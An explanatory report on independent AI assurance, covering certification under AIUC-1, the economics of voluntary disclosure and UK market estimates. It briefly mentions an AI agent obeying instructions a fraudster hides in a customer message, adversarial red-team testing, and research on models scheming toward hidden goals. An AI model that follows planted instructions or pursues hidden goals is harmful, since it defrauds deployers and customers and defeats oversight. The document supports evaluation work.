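# The market for independent AI assurance and the limits of test reports

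## What AI assurance is and who provides it

AI assurance means gathering and judging evidence about an AI system so that someone else can decide whether to rely on it. The word comes from accountancy, where an outside professional examines a company's records for people who cannot do so themselves. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) divides the work into measuring how a system functions, evaluating what the measurements mean for risk, and communicating the result. Providers range from charities that study the most advanced AI models to firms that audit a single customer-service chatbot. Readers of their reports include buyers, insurers, investors, regulators and the public.

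### The parties to a purchase

Suppose an online retailer is considering an AI customer-service agent, software that answers customers' messages and can also look up orders, issue refunds or pass cases to staff. The maker says the agent is safe, but the retailer cannot see how the maker built it. The agent might give one customer another's address, invent a returns policy, or obey an instruction that a fraudster has hidden in a message.

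Intercom, whose customer-service agent is called Fin, has announced that it holds a certificate under AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. It tells customers that the certificate is "independent validation" that its AI systems are safe. According to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, this might matter to a buyer because these agents do more than generate answers and may also read customer data, call other software and start business processes.

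The maker is the developer, the organisation that builds an AI model or system. The retailer is the deployer, which buys the system and puts it to use. An evaluator tests or audits the agent, and a relying party is anyone who acts on the evaluator's report. The retailer is one relying party, and its insurer, an investor in the maker or a regulator could be others. There may also be two developers, because a company can build an agent on a language model that it buys from another company. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gives GPT-4 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system that uses it. Good results for the model alone do not show how it will behave once the maker has connected it to a refund tool.

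Accountants have older names for these roles. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, calls them the responsible party (here the maker), the users (the retailer and others who depend on the maker's work) and the practitioner, who examines the matter and reports on it. The responsible party, the users or both may engage the practitioner, so an outside evaluator need not be someone the buyer hired. If the maker plans to publish the report on its website, where anyone may read it, ICAEW advises the practitioner to accept the work only if a typical user can be identified, because otherwise the practitioner may be unable to tell which criteria are suitable. For example, a retailer worried about refund fraud and a clinic worried about medical advice would want different criteria for the same agent.

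The common terms for who does the checking come from *Conformity assessment* (2020), published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. When the maker tests its own agent, that is a first-party activity. When the retailer's staff test the agent before buying, that is a second-party activity, because the retailer has an interest as a user. A third-party activity is done by a body that is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the product.

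Whether an assessment is first-, second- or third-party depends on who controls the work. If the maker hires a consultant and directs what the consultant does, ISO/IEC class the result as first-party. A laboratory that acts for the retailer does second-party work. An investor in the product counts as a first party, and a regulator that applies consumer protection law can count as a second party, since it represents users. The same standard distinguishes independence (freedom from another organisation's control) from impartiality (objectivity about the outcome). An evaluator could be independent but not impartial, so the source of payment matters even when the evaluator is formally a third party.

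*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) defines third-party assessment more broadly than ISO/IEC does, as any assessment by people outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, this would include colleagues from another department of the same firm. The ISO/IEC definition suits the retailer better, because the retailer wants to know whether the maker could have changed the findings. Under that definition, a third-party evaluator is an organisation that neither built the system nor is buying it.

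### Test, evaluation, audit, certification, assurance

Each of these five words would give the retailer different information about the agent, though people often use them interchangeably.

ISO/IEC defines testing as determining one or more characteristics of a thing by following a procedure. Suppose a laboratory sends the agent 200 fraudulent refund requests and finds that it pays out six. This result describes one version of the agent, with one set of tools and instructions, on one date. The procedure does not determine whether six is too many.

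Evaluation is a wider term. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) applies it to any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI models and systems, or of the organisations that operate them. An evaluator might ask whether the six payouts share a cause, what sort of message produces them, and how much money a patient fraudster could extract. The paper defines verification separately as confirming a specific claim, such as a maker's advertised figure that its agent stops 95 per cent of fraudulent requests. An evaluator can look beyond such claims for weaknesses that the maker never mentioned.

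In an audit, the auditor starts with a list of requirements and collects evidence to determine how far the maker meets them. For this agent, the list might include staff approval for any refund above £100, a log of every action the agent takes, and a test for hidden instructions carried out within the past three months. The auditor would read the logs and settings, interview staff, and report which requirements the maker meets. Much therefore depends on who wrote the list and how well. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology writes that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". For example, six payouts in 200 can be judged a pass or a failure only if someone has set a threshold.

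Certification is the formal statement that may come afterwards. ISO/IEC define it as a third party's statement, issued after a review and a decision, that the product has demonstrably fulfilled the specified requirements. The same statement from the maker about its own product is a declaration. The retailer learns from a certificate that the agent met the standard, but may never see the six payouts. ISO/IEC also point out that a certificate is not a contractual or legal guarantee.

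The AIUC-1 certificate shows how the activities fit together. A start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), launched the standard in 2025, and Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) sets out the procedure from an auditor's side:

1. The parties settle which agents are in scope, usually starting with those that have the most autonomy or the most sensitive data.
2. AIUC compares the maker's policies, documents and technical safeguards with the standard and works with the maker to close the gaps.
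3. AIUC attacks the agent with adversarial scenarios, looking for invented answers, leaked data, harmful outputs and unsafe use of tools.
4. An independent auditor examines the evidence and determines whether the maker conforms to the standard.

The audit process takes most organisations four to eight weeks. Schellman distinguishes the AIUC-1 certificate from one under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI as a whole. A maker could hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate even if no outsider had tried to trick its refund agent. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser advises buyers to find out exactly which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the AIUC-1 audit covered. If the auditor examined a version that could only answer questions, the retailer still knows little about one that can pay out money.

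Accreditation is a further layer, in which an authoritative body attests that the checkers are competent and impartial. In the UK that body is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service. AIUC itself accredits the auditors for AIUC-1.

Assurance is the broadest of the five. Kim and colleagues distinguish it from audit in three ways. Auditors look at outcomes, while assurance also covers the process that produced them. Audits mostly come after deployment, while assurance can run throughout a system's life. Auditors look for failures to comply, while assurance providers work with the organisation to improve the system. The researchers tried their method on a large private firm's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They interviewed the people involved and used a rubric of good practice for each stage of development. Applied to the retailer's purchase,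 the same method would cover matters that can't be tested with any batch of refund requests, such as who may change the refund limit and who takes over when the agent fails.

The terms "audit" and "assurance" do not yet have settled meanings. Brundage and colleagues use "audit" for work that includes examining a company's internal practices and continues through development and deployment, which is close to what Kim and colleagues call "assurance". Kim and colleagues say they chose their word partly to avoid the punitive associations of "audit". The disagreement is mostly about labels, since both accounts describe somebody judging evidence on behalf of someone who has to make a decision.

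Most of these activities concern the past. A test result describes what the agent did on a given day, and an audit describes records that already exist. A certificate also states that the maker has met the requirements, but buyers continue to rely on it after it is issued. AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter between annual audits, and between tests buyers treat the last finding as if it still held. ISO/IEC call this repeated checking surveillance, and they allow the issuer to suspend or withdraw a statement when the product no longer meets the requirements.

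Validation is the only term in the ISO/IEC vocabulary that can apply to claims about an intended future use. Verification concerns events that have already happened or results already obtained. Validation still gives limited assurance, since ISO/IEC define it as confirming that a claim is *plausible* for a specific use. But it fits the retailer's question, which is whether this agent, connected to the retailer's own order system, will treat the retailer's customers acceptably next year. An assurance provider who concludes that the agent is fit for that use is making a claim about its future behaviour. The six payouts in 200 are evidence about that claim, but someone still has to argue whether they support it.

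### The kinds of provider

Developers and deployers can both carry out assurance on their own systems. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) says outside providers can also offer independent verification and do assurance work for firms that lack the skills in house. Some outside providers charge fees, while others are independent researchers in universities or civil society, as Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* notes.

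Few organisations provide assurance for the most advanced general-purpose models. METR, short for Model Evaluation & Threat Research, is a non-profit that studies what such models can do and what risks follow. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments, and it gives technical help to the European AI Office. Transluce, another non-profit, builds tools for examining how models behave, and one of its staff co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*.

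Apollo Research came to evaluation from safety research, and its early work was on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues a goal. It tested OpenAI's o1 model before its public release and says it ran evaluations for all the major laboratories in 2025. In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose, and that a separate team would build safety products, starting with software to monitor AI agents. It has since argued for embedded evaluators, outside staff who work inside a developer with an employee's access.

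Governments have built their own institutes. The UK AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, researches the risks of advanced AI and tests ways to reduce them. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Brundage and colleagues, pre-release tests by the two bodies have found safety problems that developers then fixed. The UK government describes the British institute's remit as security risks from advanced AI rather than assurance across the whole supply chain, so a retailer choosing an AI agent to handle refunds would need another assurance provider.

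Anyone seeking AI assurance would probably look to companies that already audit accounts, certify products or inspect management systems. BSI, the UK's national standards body, sells a service that examines an AI system's algorithms, models and datasets to check that it performs as intended. Its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* adds an audit of the operational controls around AI agents, and BSI also certifies organisations under ISO/IEC 42001. The accounting firm Sensiba is provisionally accredited to conduct AIUC-1 audits, which include reviewing an agent's production code, configuration and logs.

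Specialist firms offer a narrower range of services. Schellman, the first authorised AIUC-1 assessor, says it acts only as an assessor and does no consulting. Irregular concentrates on cybersecurity and has evaluated what OpenAI's GPT-5 can do in that field.

Evaluators of advanced models and auditors of business products seldom examine the same thing, yet the retailer's agent may depend on the work of both. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company that builds on someone else's model is fully credible only if an auditor has also examined that model. This is a demanding condition for an agent whose worst failure may be a mistaken refund. Still, the agent's auditor is limited by what outsiders know about the underlying model.

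The retailer still has to ask who will pay for evidence and what that evidence can show, which are also the central questions for the field. The retailer wants the evidence, the maker is best placed to supply it, and insurers, investors and the public could all use it without having commissioned it. The second question arises because the retailer will run a later version of the agent than the one tested, on its own systems, for customers whose messages were not in any test.

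## When evidence about an AI system is worth its price

An economic argument implies that the maker of a good refund agent should pay to prove its quality even if no law requires it. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) credits George Akerlof with showing in 1970 that good sellers may be unable to profit from quality that buyers cannot see. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued in 1981 that if sellers can prove their quality at no cost, they will do so voluntarily, and buyers will learn as much as they would if the law required every seller to disclose it.

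### From hidden quality to voluntary proof

Suppose five makers sell refund agents that are worth £100,000, £200,000, £300,000, £400,000 and £500,000 to the retailer. Each maker knows what its own agent is worth, but the retailer cannot tell the agents apart, so it offers the average value, £300,000, for any of them. If supplying an agent costs its maker 90 per cent of the agent's value, the makers of the two best agents would lose money at that price, so they leave the market. The retailer then lowers its offer to £200,000, the average value of the remaining three, but the best of those costs £270,000 to supply, so its maker leaves too. The next maker leaves for the same reason, and only the worst agent is still on sale. Akerlof called the bad products in such a market "lemons", American slang for bad used cars.

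Suppose each maker can get a free and fully reliable test report. The maker of the £500,000 agent publishes its report, because it would rather have its agent valued at £500,000 than at the £300,000 average. The maker of the £400,000 agent does the same. The retailer can then work out that a silent maker has one of the three remaining agents, which are worth £200,000 on average. That gives the maker of the £300,000 agent a reason to publish, and then the maker of the £200,000 agent. Only the maker of the worst agent stays silent, and the retailer can infer that its agent is worth £100,000. Economists call this process unravelling. If it worked for AI, the retailer could ask every maker for a test report and assume the worst of any maker that had none.

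*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews research from healthcare, education and finance showing that unravelling often fails to happen. The argument for unravelling holds only if sellers know their own quality, buyers are suspicious of sellers who stay silent, and proof is cheap and believable. There are reasons to doubt all three conditions for AI.

### Why a maker might stay silent

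The maker of a refund agent knows more than the retailer about how the agent was built, but may not know how often it will pay a fraudster. The maker may have built the agent on another company's language model, and has never seen it work with this retailer's order system. Even the developers of the most advanced models have learned of safety problems from outside testers before release.

When some sellers do not know their own quality, sellers with bad news can keep quiet and pass for uninformed ones, a point that *Certification Design with Common Values* credits to a 1985 paper by Ronald Dye. Suppose 20 of 100 agents are bad, and a representative group of 40 makers have tested their agents with a perfectly accurate test. Of these, 32 get good results and publish them, while eight get bad results and say nothing. The silent group now contains those eight bad agents and the 60 untested ones,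 of which 12 are bad. A retailer that reasons perfectly will conclude that a silent maker's agent has a 29 per cent chance of being bad, which is higher than the original 20 per cent but far from certainty. A maker can therefore test in private and lose little by keeping a bad result to itself.

Buyers may also be less suspicious of missing information than they should be. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a laboratory game in which a sender with private information chose whether to reveal it to a receiver. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was withheld, unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. Senders withheld more when they expected receivers to be less sceptical, and their expectations were accurate on average. A retailer that buys one customer-service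 agent every few years gets very little such feedback.

Even sellers with the best products may choose not to disclose their quality. *Incomplete Disclosure* examines a voluntary scheme for restaurant hygiene grades. Its evidence suggests that the better A-grade restaurants did not display their grade, while weaker A and stronger B restaurants did so to stand out. A famous AI developer might likewise see no need for a certificate that a start-up would want. A retailer that treated every missing certificate as a bad sign would then misjudge the famous developer.

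Partial disclosure is harder to interpret than silence. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, imagines a furnace salesman who shows a customer a chart on which one model has a lower lifetime cost. The customer does not know which other charts the salesman could have shown. A company that makes AI agents for handling refunds could run tests for fraud, privacy and invented policies, then publish only the best result. A retailer can count the missing results against the company only if it knows which tests a careful company would have run.

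Proving an agent's quality also costs money. If a report in the five-agent example costs £60,000, the makers of the three best agents still publish. The maker of the £200,000 agent does not, because it would have £140,000 left after paying for the report, whereas by staying silent it can expect £150,000, the average value of the two agents without reports. Buyers then can't tell a decent agent from the worst one. The cost is hardest on small makers, because a large maker can spread it over many customers. An audit can also take weeks of staff time, which adds to the cost.

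A retailer that cannot judge an agent may be no better at judging an evaluator. Two evaluators might both report that an agent passed, although one spent an afternoon with it and the other spent a month trying to defraud it. If the retailer cannot tell the reports apart, it will pay no more for an agent that passed the harder test, and the maker has little reason to choose that test. The lemons problem thus recurs in the market for reports. Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* predicts that demand will grow as the quality of assurance improves, and notes that evaluators often struggle to get the access they need for meaningful work. The evaluator's incentives also matter, particularly when the maker pays the fee.

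### What a report is worth to the buyer

A report is worth something to the retailer only if some possible result would change its decision. Suppose the agent will gain the retailer £500,000 if it works and lose it £1,000,000 if it fails, and the retailer puts the chance of failure at 20 per cent. Without a test, the expected value of buying is

0.8 × £500,000 − 0.2 × £1,000,000 = £200,000.

Now suppose an evaluator offers a test that catches 80 per cent of bad agents and wrongly fails 10 per cent of good ones. Out of 100 agents like this one, 80 are good, and 72 of those pass. The other 20 are bad, and four of those pass. A retailer that buys only after a pass therefore has an expected value of

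0.72 × £500,000 − 0.04 × £1,000,000 = £320,000.

The report is worth up to £120,000, the difference between the two figures. All of this value comes from rejecting the 24 agents that fail. The retailer gives up the gains from eight good agents but avoids large losses from the other 16. A perfect test would be worth £200,000.

The report's value depends heavily on what the retailer already believes and who bears the loss. The table changes one of these at a time.

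| Situation | Buyer's expected value with no test | Buyer's expected value if it buys only after a pass | Most the buyer would pay for the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of failure, buyer bears the whole loss | £200,000 | £320,000 | £120,000 |
| 2% chance of failure, buyer bears the whole loss | £470,000 | £437,000 | £0 |
| 20% chance of failure, outsiders bear £900,000 of the loss | £380,000 | £356,000 | £0 |

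If 2 per cent of agents are bad, most failed tests are false alarms. Out of 1,000 agents, 98 good ones and 16 bad ones fail the test, so an agent that fails has only a 14 per cent chance of being bad. The retailer would lose twice as much from a bad agent as it would gain from a good one, so buying makes sense as long as the chance that the agent is bad is below one in three. The retailer would therefore buy the agent even after a failed test, so it has no reason to pay for the test.

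With these stakes, the report has some value when the retailer estimates the chance of failure at between about 6 and 69 per cent. Above that range, the retailer would refuse the agent even if it passed the test. Larger losses lower both ends of the range. If a failure could cost more than about £3.1 million, for example because the agent might leak the whole customer database, the same test would have some value even at a 2 per cent chance of failure.

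The retailer's estimate could also be wrong. If it believes the chance of failure is 2 per cent when it is 20 per cent, it will refuse to pay anything for a report that would have been worth £120,000 to it. Partnership on AI expects demand for assurance to rise as people come to appreciate the risks of AI. The example suggests why, since the buyers who would gain most from a report may be those who see no need for one.

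The value of a report also depends on what the buyer can learn about the agent in other ways. Dranove and Jin list brands, warranties and the buyer's own experience among the alternatives. Suppose the retailer runs its own trial, which catches half of the bad agents and never rejects a good one. The trial alone raises the expected value of the decision from £200,000 to £300,000. If the outside test's errors are independent of the trial's, adding the test raises the figure to £340,000, so the report is now worth only £40,000. It is worth even less if the outside test tends to catch the same faults as the trial. An evaluator's report is therefore more valuable when it covers problems that an ordinary trial would miss, such as a rare instruction that makes the agent reveal a customer's address.

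Dranove and Jin also explain that warranties often cover only narrow failures and are uncommon for professional services, whose quality customers find hard to judge even afterwards. A refund agent's work can be similarly hard to judge, since the retailer may never discover which refunds went to fraudsters.

### When other people bear the loss or share the benefit

In the third row of the table, the retailer still faces a 20 per cent chance of failure, but it would bear only £100,000 of the £1,000,000 loss. The rest would fall on outsiders, such as shoppers whose bank details the agent leaked. An agent that fails the test has a two-in-three chance of being bad, but buying it would still be a reasonable gamble for the retailer, which could gain £500,000 and lose only £100,000. The retailer would therefore ignore a failed test, so the report has no value to it.

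The report is still worth £120,000 to society as a whole if a failed test stops the purchase. Outsiders would be £144,000 better off on average, and the retailer would be £24,000 worse off. Publishing the report would not secure that benefit, because the retailer would read it and buy anyway. One way to change the retailer's decision is to make it liable for more of the harm. In this example, the report starts to have value for the retailer once the retailer bears more than £250,000 of the loss.

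The outsiders could pay for the test themselves and compensate the retailer for not using the AI agent. But they may be thousands of shoppers who each have only a few pounds at stake and do not know that the retailer is considering one. Dranove and Jin, citing the political scientist James Q. Wilson, describe a similar difficulty in politics. Laws that force sellers to disclose information are hard to pass because millions of consumers each gain a little, while a few sellers bear the cost and lobby against the laws.

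Free riding can also hold back buyers who would bear the whole loss themselves. Suppose ten retailers are considering the same agent, and a report costs £200,000. The report is worth £120,000 to each retailer, so none would buy it alone, even though it is worth £1.2 million to the ten combined. If the report cost £50,000, any one of them would gain by paying for it, but each would do better to wait for another to buy and publish it.

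The accounting professor Clive Lennox makes the same point about company audits in *Voluntary Versus Mandatory Audits*, an article for Singapore's accountancy body, ISCA. A bank or potential shareholder can use audited accounts without paying for the audit, and their use doesn't make the accounts less useful to anyone else. Economists call this a public good. If audits are voluntary, companies may buy fewer than society would want. Lennox adds that this argument is weak when few people benefit without paying, and in that case he would let shareholders decide whether to have an audit.

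Buyers of AI systems have more reason to wait for somebody else to pay for a test report when many of them could use the same report. Thousands of companies may build on the same language model, and all of them could use a good report on it. A test of one agent connected to one retailer's order system is much less useful to anyone else. The retailer has less reason to wait for somebody else to test its set-up, but it also has nobody to share the cost with.

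Buyers could share the cost of testing, as subscribers to a consumer magazine do. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*, written for the UK government, suggests encouraging consortiums for AI assurance. It lists the market's main barriers, which include coordination failures and people benefiting from assurance without paying for it. The maker could instead pay for a single report and recover the cost through the price it charges all its customers. This prevents much of the free riding but lets the maker choose its own examiner.

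### Audited accounts and the cost of borrowing

Company audits can show whether relying parties reward sellers for independent evidence. Most private companies in the United States can choose whether to have their accounts audited, and their banks decide what interest to charge. *The Value of Financial Statement Verification in Debt Financing* (Minnis, 2011) found that audited companies paid significantly less to borrow. An earlier version, the 2010 doctoral thesis of the same title, covers 26,005 company-years of accounts, about a quarter of them audited, and estimates the average difference at 0.64 percentage points. On a $1 million loan this would save a company $6,400 a year, so the audit would have to cost less than that to pay for itself through interest alone.

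Well-run companies may be more likely to choose an audit, and banks might have charged them less even without one. Minnis tried to account for this by modelling the choice of an audit and the interest rate together. He used differences in regulation between American states, such as the rules for licensing accountants, which should affect how many companies have audits without directly affecting what banks charge.

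Minnis also found signs that the audits improved the information itself. When banks set interest rates, they gave more weight to figures such as profits relative to interest payments if an auditor had checked them. Audited profits also predicted the next year's cash flow better than unaudited profits did. Much of the improvement came from accruals, the entries that record income or costs before cash changes hands, where management has the most room for error or manipulation. A buyer of an AI system also wants past evidence that predicts future performance.

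Cassar (2011), in *Discussion of The Value of Financial Statement Verification in Debt Financing*, gives reasons for caution. The sample left out companies that prepared their accounts without an outside accountant, which is the most common arrangement among private firms. The analysis also lacked information on loan terms and on the owners, and a banker who has known an owner for years may rely on that more than on any accounts. Cassar reports doubts about whether the state regulations isolated the effect of the audit. He also notes that a study of 1,481 American companies found no link between audits and interest rates, while a Korean study found that audited companies paid lower rates and that rates fell for companies that began having audits.

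More recent evidence points the other way. In *Cost of debt for private firms revisited*, Ichev, Koren and colleagues (2026) studied 7,420 small private companies between 2006 and 2022, none of which had to have an audit. Those that chose to have an audit paid interest rates at least about 1.7 percentage points higher than those that did not. The researchers attribute the difference to risky companies seeking audits because they would otherwise have struggled to borrow. An audit might therefore be worth its price to a company that borrows at a high rate, if it could not have borrowed without one.

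Comparing AI makers with and without certificates would raise the same problem. Some makers will seek a certificate because their agents are good and they want to prove it. Others will seek one because customers already distrust them, and these makers might charge less than their uncertified rivals even if the certificate helped them sell.

A change in British law allowed a cleaner test of whether silence, in this case going without an audit, counts as bad news. *Voluntary audits versus mandatory audits* (Lennox and Pittman, 2011) covers 5,139 companies that had to have an audit until 2003 and could stop in 2004. The 3,440 that kept the audit received better credit ratings, even after allowing for changes in size and performance. An auditor had checked their accounts in both years, so the improvement probably came from what their choice revealed about them. Ratings fell for the 1,699 that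 dropped the audit, but that fall reflects both the loss of checked accounts and the bad impression the decision made.

So the raters, unlike many players in the laboratory game, did treat the absence of an audit as bad news. This was easier because every company had just had an audit, so a company without one in 2004 had clearly decided to stop. The audits were also cheap, with average fees in 2003 of £5,680 for companies that later kept them and £4,270 for those that did not. By contrast, a retailer that finds no certificate on an AI agent cannot tell whether the maker failed the audit, judged it too expensive or has never heard of it.

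Lennox uses this to argue against compulsory audits. If every company must have one, lenders can no longer learn anything from a company's decision to volunteer. But lenders would still gain from having every company's accounts checked, and the study does not show which benefit is greater.

### Hygiene grades in restaurant windows

Restaurant grading in Los Angeles County provides evidence from ordinary consumers. Inspectors had visited the county's restaurants for years, but diners seldom learned the results. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, and within a month the county had voted to make restaurants display a grade card in the window. The rule took effect in January 1998. It first applied only in parts of the county, and cities adopted it at different times.

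Jin and Leslie compared inspection results and tax records from before and after restaurants began displaying hygiene grade cards. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change with its hygiene score. Afterwards, an A grade brought in about 5 per cent more revenue than a B, and inspection scores rose by about 5 per cent. Restaurants in cities where display was voluntary improved almost as much as those in cities that required it, though they may have expected it to become mandatory soon.

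Higher scores could mean cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors. To find out which, Jin and Leslie looked at hospital admissions for food-related illness and attributed a 20 per cent fall to the cards. This became the study's best-known result, and officials and commentators often cited it when other places debated introducing grades.

*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that the result did not hold up. The original study used hospital data from 1995 to 1999. Data going back to 1983 showed that a large salmonella outbreak in Southern California, linked mainly to eggs, was already fading when the grade cards arrived. Reported salmonella cases fell by 41 per cent in 1998 in Orange County, which did not grade its restaurants, and by 20 per cent in Los Angeles. Applied to the rest of Southern California, the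 original method showed the same "effect" of grade cards, although none of those counties had changed its grading policy.

*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading: Reply* (2019) defended the original conclusion. It confirmed that admissions in Los Angeles had fallen relative to central and northern California, but found no statistically significant fall relative to the rest of Southern California. It suggested that the Los Angeles rule might also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties. This is possible, but it would not explain why salmonella cases in Orange County were already falling in 1996. The outbreak is the more likely explanation for most of the decline.

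Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores. But the hospital data were the main evidence that the higher scores reflected cleaner kitchens. Without them, the original study still shows that diners responded to the grades and that scores went up, but it doesn't show how much safer the food became. AI makers could likewise improve their results on a published test by preparing for it, with little benefit to the people who use their agents.

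How buyers see a result also matters. In *Digitizing Disclosure*, researchers worked with San Francisco and the review site Yelp to post hygiene scores on restaurants' pages. Posting the scores reduced purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12 per cent relative to the others, and a prominent alert about poor hygiene reduced them by a further 9 per cent. The alert also made a restaurant less likely to receive a second alert.

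### How far AI resembles these markets

Like a bank or a restaurant customer, the retailer cannot easily check some of what the seller knows. The older markets suggest that buyers respond to independent evidence when it is easy to see and compare, but several of the conditions that helped in those markets are weaker in AI.

Banks make many loans and see which borrowers repay, so they can learn how much an audit is worth. Few retailers buy enough AI agents to learn this way, though an insurer covering hundreds of agents might. Company auditors also work from long-established accounting rules, while AIUC-1 dates only from 2025. To match Minnis's result on cash flow, researchers would need to show that test results predict what agents do later, for example that agents with better results make fewer wrongful refunds.

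The hygiene cards had advantages that a voluntary AI certificate lacks. County inspectors visited every restaurant, mostly at random times, and graded them all on the same scale. Under AIUC-1, a maker decides whether to apply and helps choose which of its agents the audit will cover. The retailer can compare the certified makers but learns much less about the uncertified ones.

Diners who read a restaurant's hygiene card are also the people who might get food poisoning. But when an AI refund agent leaks a shopper's address, it was the retailer who chose the agent, and the shopper probably never saw a report on it. The retailer may have had little to lose if the agent failed.

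## What buyers of AI systems ask for and pay for

Published estimates of the AI assurance market mostly measure what suppliers produce, and contain much less information about what buyers such as the retailer spend on independent tests. The British estimates are among the most detailed, and they come from a government that wants the industry to grow. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned the consultancy Frontier Economics to measure the UK market and published the results in *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024).

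### Who earns the £1.01 billion

DSIT counted about 524 firms that supplied AI assurance goods or services in the UK in 2024. They employed about 12,500 people on this work and generated £1.01 billion in gross value added, which is the value of what firms produce minus the cost of the goods and services they bought to produce it. This differs from the total their customers paid.

The largest group is 225 AI developers. Another 182 are diversified firms, which sell assurance alongside other services, and 33 are companies that use AI and do assurance in house. Only 84 specialise in AI assurance. The total therefore includes companies that build AI systems as well as independent firms that examine them. It excludes charities and universities because they do not sell commercial services, so a British equivalent of METR would not be counted.

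The 84 specialists contributed £0.36 billion, or about 36 per cent of the total. This figure is only a rough guide to the third-party share. Diversified firms also do some independent work, which would push the share up. But assurance suppliers also sell consulting, training and software, so part of the specialists' income does not come from assessing a particular system for somebody else. The UK government, in its 2025 roadmap, calls third-party firms "a relatively small portion" of the market. The amount spent on having an outsider test a specific product, as the retailer would want, remains unknown.

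DSIT also estimates that buyers might spend between £1.08 billion and £5.05 billion more than the market's turnover. The high estimate is nearly five times the low one.

### How £6.53 billion became £18.8 billion

Frontier Economics projected that the market would reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it kept growing at about the rate of the previous five years, even if many of today's barriers remained. That is growth of 18 to 19 per cent a year from the 2024 figure. When DSIT published the projection, in its summary the figure depended on the UK realising opportunities for growth, and in the minister's foreword it depended on the government taking action, rather than on the trend continuing. The UK government's press release, *Ensuring trust in AI to unlock £6.5 billion over next decade*, described the market as "set to grow six-fold".

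Ten months later the government's roadmap gave a figure of more than £18.8 billion for the same year. The roadmap starts from the same 524 firms and £1.01 billion, but its figure applies "if barriers to widespread AI adoption are addressed" and would require growth of about 30 per cent a year. Wider adoption would expand the assurance market because there would be more systems to check. But the increase of more than £12 billion comes from a more hopeful assumption about adoption, not from new evidence that buyers were paying for assurance.

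In a paper co-published by the Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, analysts claimed that AI assurance could be worth over £18 billion a year to the UK by 2030. That figure is similar to the government's, which can add to the confusion, but the date is five years earlier.

### Why buyers order so few outside tests

Partnership on AI, a non-profit that large technology companies founded in 2016, concludes in its report on demand that companies seek independent assurance because of regulation, liability or market expectations. In *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?*, Pratt, a member of its staff, gives four reasons why demand has stalled. Regulators have not made clear what they expect, and few companies know what an outside evaluator could do for them. Companies also worry about exposing proprietary systems, and they know little about the risks of newer systems.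 Monitoring after deployment is the service customers request least, although the retailer's agent could change or meet new kinds of fraud after the sale.

Partnership on AI also polled attendees at a workshop it ran in Glasgow with the UK's National Physical Laboratory. Of 76 respondents, 46 per cent chose legislation as a promising way to raise demand. Greater transparency, through registers of AI uses and incident reports, came second with 41 per cent. Insurance and legal protection for assured systems were less popular. According to Pratt, 52 per cent of attendees named low demand as one of the field's biggest gaps.

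The respondents were attending a conference on AI standards, and they included people who research, regulate or provide assurance. Their answers are informed opinion about the market, not a survey of customers, and some respondents would gain from a law requiring companies to hire evaluators. Firms with a commercial interest in assurance also contributed to the wider project. Wahl (2026), in *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market*, discloses that a colleague at the AI insurance firm Armilla took part in an earlier workshop that informed the report on demand. Resaro, the testing company that produced *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance*, is a partner in the same series.

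DSIT surveyed 1,347 business leaders in seven industries, a group closer to the people who sign contracts. Almost all knew of risk assessments (98 per cent) and performance testing (94 per cent). Far fewer knew of red teaming (35 per cent), in which testers attack a system to make it fail, or of model cards (37 per cent), short documents that describe a model's intended uses, test results and known limits. These figures measure familiarity, so many of the 94 per cent may never have paid for a test.

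Procurement staff seem to have the same difficulty. In March 2026, the trade association techUK held a half-day workshop for vendors, buyers, lawyers, risk managers and policy specialists. techUK reported in *Lessons from the AI procurement frontline* (2026) that buyers rarely ask for model cards, largely because most procurement professionals do not know how to interpret them. It added that vendors disclose too little and that buyers lack the leverage or technical knowledge to demand more. This was the view of one workshop and not a count of real purchases, but it is notable that techUK published it, because its members include companies that sell AI.

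The workshop also found that vendors regularly switch on AI features in products a customer already has under contract, sometimes without the customer's knowledge. Suppose a routine update gives the retailer's help-desk software an agent that can issue refunds. Nobody at the retailer decided to buy an agent, so there was no obvious moment to ask for a test report.

Buyers who do want a test may struggle to choose a tester. Fathom, an American organisation that brings together AI users and assurance providers and argues for independent verification, interviewed several providers for its paper *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, said that clients cannot tell which firms are able to do the work. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, said that in every engagement she has to help the client define what a good result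 would be. Defining this separately for each client makes tests more relevant, but also slower to arrange and hard to compare. Both interviewees sell services in the market they were describing.

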